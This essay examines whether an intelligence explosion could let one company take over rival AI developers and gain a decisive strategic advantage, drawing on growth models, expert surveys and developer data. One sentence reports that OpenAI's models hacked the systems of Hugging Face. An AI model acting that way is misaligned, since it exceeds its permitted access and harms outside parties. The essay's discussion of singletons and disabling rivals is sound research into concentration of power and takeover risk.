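# Could an intelligence explosion let one company take over the leading AI developers and gain a decisive advantage?

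## What the question asks and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress keeps speeding up. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, often dated 1965) used the full name "intelligence explosion" and defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could then do the same.

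Good wrote about mankind and its machines, but in these passages he didn't discuss who owns the machines. Today the owner is usually a company. A small group of companies, called frontier developers, build AI models at or near the state of the art. If AI began to improve itself inside one of them, could that company take over the others, and could it gain power that nobody can check? The question combines a claim about technology with a claim about business and politics, and a person can accept the first but reject the second.

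### The chain of steps

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects public statements by researchers and heads of AI companies and sorts them into three outlooks. One of these, the "dominance doctrine", is the view that the first actor to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses the brightest people in every field, will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. On this view, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the pace of progress is limited by the quality of the best available AI instead of the supply of human experts. Whoever has the best AI therefore improves fastest, and a small lead keeps growing. The leader then turns its AI to weapons, cyberattacks and industrial production, until it can easily disable its opponents and stop their AI programmes by threat or by force.

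Amadori and colleagues write mostly about states. A company has no army, but it can buy its rivals, which states seldom do. Adapted to a company, the chain of steps is as follows.

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. One developer gets there first, and its lead over the followers grows.
3. The leader gains control of its rivals or of the things they depend on, such as researchers, money and compute (the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI).
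4. The enlarged company gains power that no other company and no government can resist.

If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have about a 6 per cent chance. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, the figure would be about 41 per cent. These odds are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, but they show how much the overall chance depends on whether each step is merely plausible or close to certain.

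At least one developer has told investors that the leading companies' advantage will grow. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds of development. A company raising money has an incentive to believe this, or to let investors believe it, so the deck is better evidence of what developers hope for than of what will happen.

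How much a lead is worth depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less. A leader would finish a three-month takeoff before a rival six months behind began its own, but would be only a tenth of the way through a five-year one.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains what sets the speed of an intelligence explosion by comparing it to the Chicago nuclear reactor of 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons per old one. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. For AI, *k* corresponds to how much further improvement an AI gains by applying its improved ability to AI research. In Yudkowsky's sketch, if *k* is below 1, the easy discoveries run out and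 self-improvement dies out. If *k* is just above 1, the economy grows faster than before, but the whole world contributes to AI progress and no single AI system adds more than a tiny share, so one company has little room to pull far ahead. Only a *k* well above 1 would produce a hard takeoff, in which the first system to reach that level quickly leaves everything else behind.

The reactor also shows how delays slow growth. With a *k* of 1.0006, its neutron count doubled every two minutes, because the reaction needed a small share of neutrons that arrived late. With the same *k* from prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. AI research also has slow and fast feedback loops. A chip factory takes years to build, whereas a developer can rewrite software in days. This is why there is special interest in a software intelligence explosion,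 which better algorithms alone would drive on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing by analogy, and he left the actual returns for AI as an open problem.

### Buying before or after the explosion

The chain leaves open when the buying happens. In one version, a company already rich from search, cloud computing or advertising buys AI developers years before the explosion, while they are cheap and nobody knows which of them will matter. The explosion then starts inside a group it owns. The company needs money and good guesses, but no lead in AI. The plan fails if the explosion begins at a developer the company did not buy.

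In the other version, a developer pulls ahead first and uses the proceeds to buy the rest, though by then it may no longer need them. It is already clear who is ahead, but time is short. Before the others catch up, the leader has to turn its technical lead into a very large amount of money (or into shares that sellers will accept), find owners willing to sell when AI looks most valuable, and get the authorities to allow the deals.

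Companies have been buying into AI for more than a decade, so there is a record to examine for the first version of the question. No company has yet bought its rivals during an intelligence explosion, so the evidence on the second version is limited to arithmetic, analogy and current law.

### Market dominance, monopoly and decisive advantage

People who discuss this subject often confuse very different outcomes. Market dominance means that one company sells most AI and can raise prices or dictate terms, though it is still subject to courts, tax offices and competition authorities. A monopoly on frontier AI means that only one company can build the best models, while others may still sell weaker ones. That company may not dominate the market if most customers are content with cheaper, weaker models, and it can lose its monopoly as soon as a competitor catches up.

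The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the largest outcome, a decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary of the relevant chapter for a reading group, records his definition of the term as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The holder of such an advantage might use it to create what Bostrom had earlier called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would qualify. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, but he warned that a bad one would lack the outside correctives available when a single state goes wrong, since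 other states can overtake that state, its people can leave, and better ideas can come in from abroad.

A monopoly on frontier AI would not automatically give a company a decisive advantage. Katja Grace pointed out that copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, because different people might control the copies. A company that rents its model to millions of customers is in a similar situation, though it can still cut them off.

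Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, dissented in the same post. He argued that new technologies normally spread because a small group earns more by selling or leasing its invention to the world than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. In the discussion below the post, he added that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A 10,000-fold rise on a billion dollars comes to ten trillion dollars, which a company spending 50 billion dollars a year could reach with a 200-fold rise. Bigger budgets have made Christiano's objection weaker than it was in 2014, though a 200-fold rise would still be enormous.

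He did allow for one shortcut, in which a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent because AI research capacity suddenly went from a small part of the economy to most of its value. He thought this unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming. He also thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to seize the world's resources and get away with it.

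### How the worry arose

In January 2014 Google bought the London start-up DeepMind. Google had already hired many of the field's best-known researchers and acquired several robotics companies. The scarce resource was people. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, estimated that the company employed between 5 and 50 per cent of the world's leading experts in machine learning. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal estimated that there were about 50 experts worldwide in deep learning, the most promising branch. The reporter ended by wondering what the first company with a true AI would do with the power. Bengio replied that industry was still far from it.

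People who already feared advanced AI were more worried. On web forums that winter, some of them considered the robotics firms, the machine-learning firms and the new hires together and suspected that Google meant to build a general AI. They mainly feared an accident rather than a tyranny. One commenter thought a large company might slow the dangerous research down by buying AI start-ups and setting their programmers to work on cars.

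The fear of a single owner appears much more clearly in the emails of OpenAI's founders. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that AI was probably unstoppable and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public through the two men's later lawsuit and by OpenAI itself. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because he thought it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A month later Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that many agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check.

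The founders soon suspected each other of the same ambition. OpenAI (2024) published a September 2017 message in which Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever refused Musk's terms for a new company, which included a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. They wrote that these terms could give him absolute control over AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do). They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create such a dictatorship, so they saw no sense in building a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

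Yet the same founders, who had set out to prevent a monopoly, also considered buying a scarce input so that others could not have it. Two months earlier Sutskever had written to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and that exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a chip start-up they were thinking of buying, would put them far ahead of the competition. At the time they had 600 graphics processors and believed that Google Brain, a research group, had about 100,000.

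OpenAI chose which messages to publish during a legal fight with Musk, and the selection favors its side. The messages are still good evidence that well-informed people took the danger seriously, and they also show how badly such people can misjudge a lead. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google and that everyone except Google would soon be irrelevant. He proposed folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. By the end of that year he put its chance of mattering, without a dramatic change, at zero. OpenAI did change a good deal. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 and raised the billions that Musk had said it needed. Google's lead in people and chips was real, but it did not stop OpenAI from competing.

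### The frontier developers and their owners

As of late 2026, several of the main frontier developers are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent. SpaceX owns xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, The Verge reported this year. Meta builds its models in-house, as does Alibaba in China. DeepSeek, another prominent Chinese developer, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, but Microsoft holds a minority stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold minority stakes in Anthropic. Such stakes, which are below half of a company's shares, can bring influence without control. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have other businesses to support their AI work, so they are the natural candidates to buy other developers first. OpenAI and Anthropic would more likely have to pull ahead before they could buy a developer of their own size.

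### How experts rank the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read what the others wrote, and revise their ratings. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. For each risk in their field, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to 2030.

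"Power centralization" came fourth, with a mean severity of 3.47, just behind dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, which all scored 3.49. The experts gave power centralisation an 18.0 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as they are (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8), and 11 per cent with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. The estimate for competitive dynamics, the danger that developers race and cut corners, fell further, from about 17 per cent to 7. One expert's explanation for the smaller drop for power centralisation was that the organisations developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone can hardly reverse this. When all the experts picked their three greatest worries from the full list, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation,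 second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

These numbers come from specialists in AI risk, some of whom put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than their peers and less well calibrated than practised forecasters. The experts also disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The main limitation is that the category is wide. It includes any AI-driven concentration of power and resources in "certain entities or groups", whether they are governments, a handful of companies or the rich in general, and a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars is enough to count as a catastrophe. World domination by one company is a small part of that category, so a consistent expert would give it a lower probability than the whole category.

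## How AI that does AI research could widen one company's lead

A leader's advantage in capability can grow even if a follower improves in exactly the same way. Suppose the follower repeats everything the leader does with a three-month delay. The lag, the calendar time between the two reaching the same capability, stays at three months. But the gap in capability depends on how much the leader achieves in those three months, so it grows if progress speeds up.

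Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next one to judge whether the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In historical examples, that lag was usually a few months to a few years, according to Katja Grace's summary of his chapter. The outcome is harder to predict when the takeoff lasts about as long as the lag and the follower's takeoff begins before the leader's has ended. Bostrom thought the leader might win even then, because if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

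### What a three-month lag is worth

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. With a three-month lag and a doubling every four months, the leader is 1.7 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the lag covers three doublings and the leader is 8 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the lag covers 13 doublings and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. Tripling the speed of progress cubes the ratio, so 1.7 becomes 4.8.

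A doubling every four months is close to the recent pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, or doubles about every three and a half months. Effective training compute is the raw computing power used to train a model multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. Better algorithms alone contribute about a threefold gain a year, and at that rate a company three months behind trails by a factor of only 1.3.

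Leads are small at this pace. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers and the votes are used to calculate chess-style ratings. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual chess formula, a 22-point lead means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek, at 1,424, would win almost four in ten votes against Anthropic. But these votes measure which answers people like, and a model that is much better at AI research might gain few points from it.

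On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra also estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other over the last couple of years. She thinks there is a good chance that a company with a few months' lead when AI matches human researchers would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems.

All this assumes that the follower repeats the leader's work with its own AI and just as many chips. With fewer chips, it would progress more slowly and its lag would grow. Copying and leaks would shorten the lag. So would renting the leader's AI, which followers could use to develop their own models as soon as the leader sold access to it. Anthropic already restricts this use of its AI. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that Claude Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos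 5, except that it refuses some kinds of request and gives degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI.

In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Grace noted that before an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world. During that period, the rest of the world should be improving about as fast, so an explosive gap could open only once the AI does most of that work.

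### What the ratio measures

"Capability" in these examples means algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. A developer with 8 times the algorithmic efficiency of a rival can train an equally good model with an eighth of the compute, or a better model with the same compute.

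Scores on the usual tests rise much more slowly than efficiency, and a model that is 8 times more efficient isn't 8 times as clever. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues derive a slope from Epoch AI's data that works out at about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute. If a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same, a three-month lag converts to ECI points as follows.

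| Efficiency doubles every | Leader's efficiency advantage | Equivalent lead on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.7 times | 3 points |
| Month | 8 times | 14 points |
| Week | About 8,000 times | 59 points |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. An eightfold lead would be slightly smaller than that gap. Such a lead would be a large commercial advantage, but people did useful work with the older model. The 59-point figure is a guess, because no one has data on models so far beyond the present ones.

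A company's power also depends on how many chips it has, because its efficiency advantage applies only to those chips. A company with a fifth of the world's AI chips would need software more than 4 times as efficient as everyone else's to do more work than all its rivals combined. By this measure, a lead of 1.7 is far too small. A lead of 8 is enough, which is one answer to Christiano's point that a small group with better technology usually still does less research than the rest of the world.

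How much a lead matters also depends on the kind of work AI speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, and later at messier work. A leader could then be far ahead at training models but barely ahead at running a factory or winning a lawsuit. They also warn that a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power, so the ratio can either overstate or understate the leader's advantage. Many kinds of power also depend on factories and machines, which grow more slowly than software.

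### When progress feeds on itself

The examples so far took the doubling time as given. To see whether AI research by AI would shorten it, Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *A* is the level of the software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, and *L* is the amount of research labour. In its common form, the model is

speed of improvement in *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

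The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is normally lower because people duplicate each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes", a term from economics. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the staff raises the speed by about half. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, each 1 per cent improvement takes as much research as the last. The larger β is, the more that amount grows with each improvement.

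Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in the place of *L*, and dividing by *A* to get a percentage rate, gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

Improving the software adds researchers but also uses up the easy ideas. Growth speeds up only if *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows down. This *r* has the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor, but people can try to estimate *r* from data.

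Whether doublings speed up or slow down depends on *r*, as some invented numbers illustrate. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, *r* is 2 and each doubling takes about 19 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes a little over three, and the model fits an infinite number of doublings into 21 months. That is impossible, so the model must fail as the software approaches some limit. If λ stays at 0.6 but β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2, each doubling is only 7 per cent shorter than the last, and the same infinite series takes five years. If β is 0.8, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

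If the leader stays three months ahead of its follower, then in each case it is 1.7 times ahead three months into the process. If *r* is 2, it is 2.5 times ahead after a year, almost 9 times after eighteen months and more than 50 times after twenty months. If *r* is 1.2, it is only 2.2 times ahead after two years and takes about four years to get 10 times ahead. If *r* is 0.75, its advantage shrinks from the start, even though the follower remains three months behind. An *r* slightly above 1 therefore meets the definition of an intelligence explosion but leaves rivals, customers and governments years to react. The argument that one company could suddenly become dominant depends on a larger *r* or a very fast start.

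Widening the lead this way also requires the improvement to continue for long enough. If software could improve only a thousandfold before reaching a hard limit, the leader could never be more than a thousand times ahead. The follower would reach the same limit three months after the leader, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

### Estimates of r and of the size of the explosion

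Evidence from most technologies weighs against an intelligence explosion. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and companies have kept growth steady only by hiring more of them. That alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because AI would supply the extra researchers, but it may not supply them fast enough.

If efficiency has grown at a steady pace, we can estimate *r* by dividing its growth rate by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers and chips have both grown at about that rate. This gives an *r* of 1, which is on the boundary.

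Other published estimates of efficiency growth give higher and lower values of *r*. One recent estimate, which includes all the techniques used in training, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, *r* would be 2.1. Another is that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, which would make *r* 0.8 or 0.4. These estimates don't all measure the same thing, so the range from 0.4 to 2.1 is rough, but it includes both a fizzle and an explosion within two years. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from an earlier survey of such estimates that *r* could be above 1, but that the evidence is imperfect and mixed.

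Forethought has published the best-known estimates of how large an explosion could be. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish the classic feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software, from two others, in which it improves chip design and chip production. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, guessed that the software loop had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. They based these figures on many runs of a model, with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

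One of those inputs is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. When readers questioned the range, one author replied that the numbers came from asking various people how far efficiency could go beyond that of the human brain, and that they were "especially speculative". He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the model, and that really dramatic explosions deserved more probability. A wider range makes the headline figures less certain and also raises the risk of a runaway leader.

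*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares how fast AI and human research effort grow across all of science. Human effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The paper estimates that the number of AI workers the world's chips can run grows about 25-fold a year, because more chips multiply it by 2.5 and more efficient models multiply it by ten. If AI and human effort were equal one year, the total would be about 13 times as large the next. The paper concludes that this growth could bring a century's worth of technology in a decade.

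This is weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion than it first appears. The tenfold gain in efficiency comes partly from training on more chips every year, so much of the 25-fold growth would disappear if the stock of chips stayed fixed. The calculation also covers all AI developers together. Every company that can buy chips shares in that kind of growth, so it doesn't by itself widen the leader's lead.

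### The shortage of chips for experiments

The most important objection to a software intelligence explosion is that research takes chips as well as ideas. To find out whether a new training method works, a developer usually has to train a model with it. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu measure how easily research labour can replace compute with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion requires only that *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, the stock of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers alone could have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly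 implausible.

The further σ is below 1, the more the ceiling matters. Suppose chips and researchers have equal weight in the formula and the developer starts with one unit of each. An unlimited supply of researchers can then only double the total research effort if σ is 0.5, but can raise it 16-fold if σ is 0.8. Progress would eventually slow again in both cases, but a 16-fold increase might last long enough to turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

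Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more compute per employee. Such a strong response to prices implies that chips are a good substitute for people, and this calculation gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold.

They then estimated σ again, assuming that progress depends on the number of experiments run at close to full scale rather than the raw amount of compute, since larger models may need larger experiments. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than salaries because models have grown so much. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

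The same data thus support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this could badly distort the second result, because it implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. Epoch AI later estimated, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, but their figures differ too much for anyone to rely on the result.

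Those who expect an explosion reply that good researchers get more out of each experiment by choosing better ideas, designing tests more carefully and trying things on small models first. In the second version of the model, a developer that can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. The conclusion stays the same if this skill is constant, but if AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions, the supply of useful experiments would grow without any new chips.

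A related difficulty, which is harder to avoid, is that some algorithms show their full benefit only in very large training runs. The study behind the estimates of 2.5-fold and 1.5-fold growth found that progress had been faster at the frontier than at small scale. A leader might therefore discover excellent algorithms but have to wait for more data centres to use them.

If chips do limit research, having the most chips becomes more important relative to having the best AI. The leader would then widen its lead by using the revenue from a better model to buy more chips, which help make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop already operates inside individual companies. It is slower than rewriting software, and it favours large companies that can pay for chips with money from other businesses.

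### Where the loop stood in September 2026

AI systems already do much of the work of AI research and development. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of this work its Claude models do at the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

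*AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of later models. But the 26 per cent figure measures how much of the work Claude leads, and a company can hand a quarter of its work to AI without making discoveries faster.

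OpenAI is also trying to automate research. Ghaffary mentions an early September blog post in which OpenAI gave an update on this work and said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up. Anthropic supplied its own figures and chose what to measure.

Public tests also show rapid improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems' success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Deciding which result is worth looking for is much harder than reproducing one, but Anthropic figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues show a hint of progress on that skill. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent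 of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

Speeding up one task tends to make another the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this into a model in which better technology gives the developer more AI research for the same compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, the ones that still need people hold back the rest until AI can do them too.

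Cunningham and colleagues combined the published figures to ask whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that AI would keep accelerating AI progress without more people or chips. They multiplied their *r* of 1 by the 6.5-point rise in the ECI when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. On these numbers, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

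They then estimated the actual gain. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. A year later, Anthropic staff who answered a survey estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. That is a compounded gain of 9 per cent for each of the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which is too little.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. People judge their own productivity badly, and technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 per cent per point. METR (2026) also found that a staff survey Anthropic had used in its February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Even if the human part of research did speed up fourfold, total research output would rise by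 less, because experiments also need chips.

Two other assumptions would instead favour a self-sustaining acceleration. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, *r* rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent that the fourfold figure implies. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became useful only gradually. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be 19 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their conclusion that the loop was still too weak is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, and a few better numbers from inside the companies could overturn it.

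Forecasters have thought a large acceleration unlikely. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. Growth at that rate would increase a three-month lead from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 4.8. Most of the evidence above is newer than these forecasts. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with those in the METR study, because a system could build its successor alone but no faster than people would.

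AI could also greatly accelerate research before it automates all of it, a possibility METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking. A leader's advantage could therefore start to grow while people still supervise every project and AL5 remains at zero. Outsiders might not notice. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that the public evidence consists almost entirely of patchy, voluntary releases by the companies, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Rivals have the same difficulty, since a leader that uses its best model only internally need not reveal how far ahead it is.

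## How quickly rivals could catch up

Leads at the frontier of AI have been short. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, the longest lead Epoch AI has recorded. The second longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

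Those figures count models, not companies, so a change in the lead can be a company overtaking its own model. In Epoch AI's table from mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored higher than any model Anthropic or Google then sold to the general public. On those scores, OpenAI stayed ahead of both for about six months from December 2025. But its lead was sometimes a few tenths of a point, and each score has a margin of error of several points, so some of the 17 changes are probably noise. An earlier edition of the table had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in front for two weeks in February and March, while the later edition puts it behind.

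Seven weeks is also too short for a rival to copy a model. Developers take months to build a frontier model, so a model that overtakes the leader's after seven weeks was well under way before the leader's came out. The quick changes in who leads mostly show that several companies are doing similar work at the same time.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better guide to how far the followers trail. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag therefore looks longer when measured in points than in months. Some open-weight models trail by more than four months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 had in August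 2025, using roughly a seventh of the training compute, though Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. Epoch also warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores. If followers do this more than leaders, the true lag is longer than four months.

### How know-how reaches the followers

Technological diffusion is the spread of know-how from the leader to its followers. Followers can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff, steal its models, train their own models on its answers, or make the same discoveries themselves. A lead is more likely to survive an intelligence explosion if these channels stay slow while research speeds up.

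Rivals used to learn about each other's advances mainly from published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies now say much less about their best models, but their announcements still contain hints. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson notes that OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar systems much easier to build, because it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

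AI can read a paper in seconds, so rivals could learn from published research faster during an intelligence explosion. But the leader decides whether to publish, and can withhold its findings until the takeoff is over if it lasts only a few months.

Researchers don't change employers much faster during a takeoff either. The eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper all eventually left Google, and several founded AI companies, but that took years. If a tenth of a company's researchers leave each year, only one in forty will leave during a three-month takeoff. Their knowledge is more valuable when progress is fast, but it also goes out of date sooner. And once AI does most of the research, the staff may not know much about how the latest model works.

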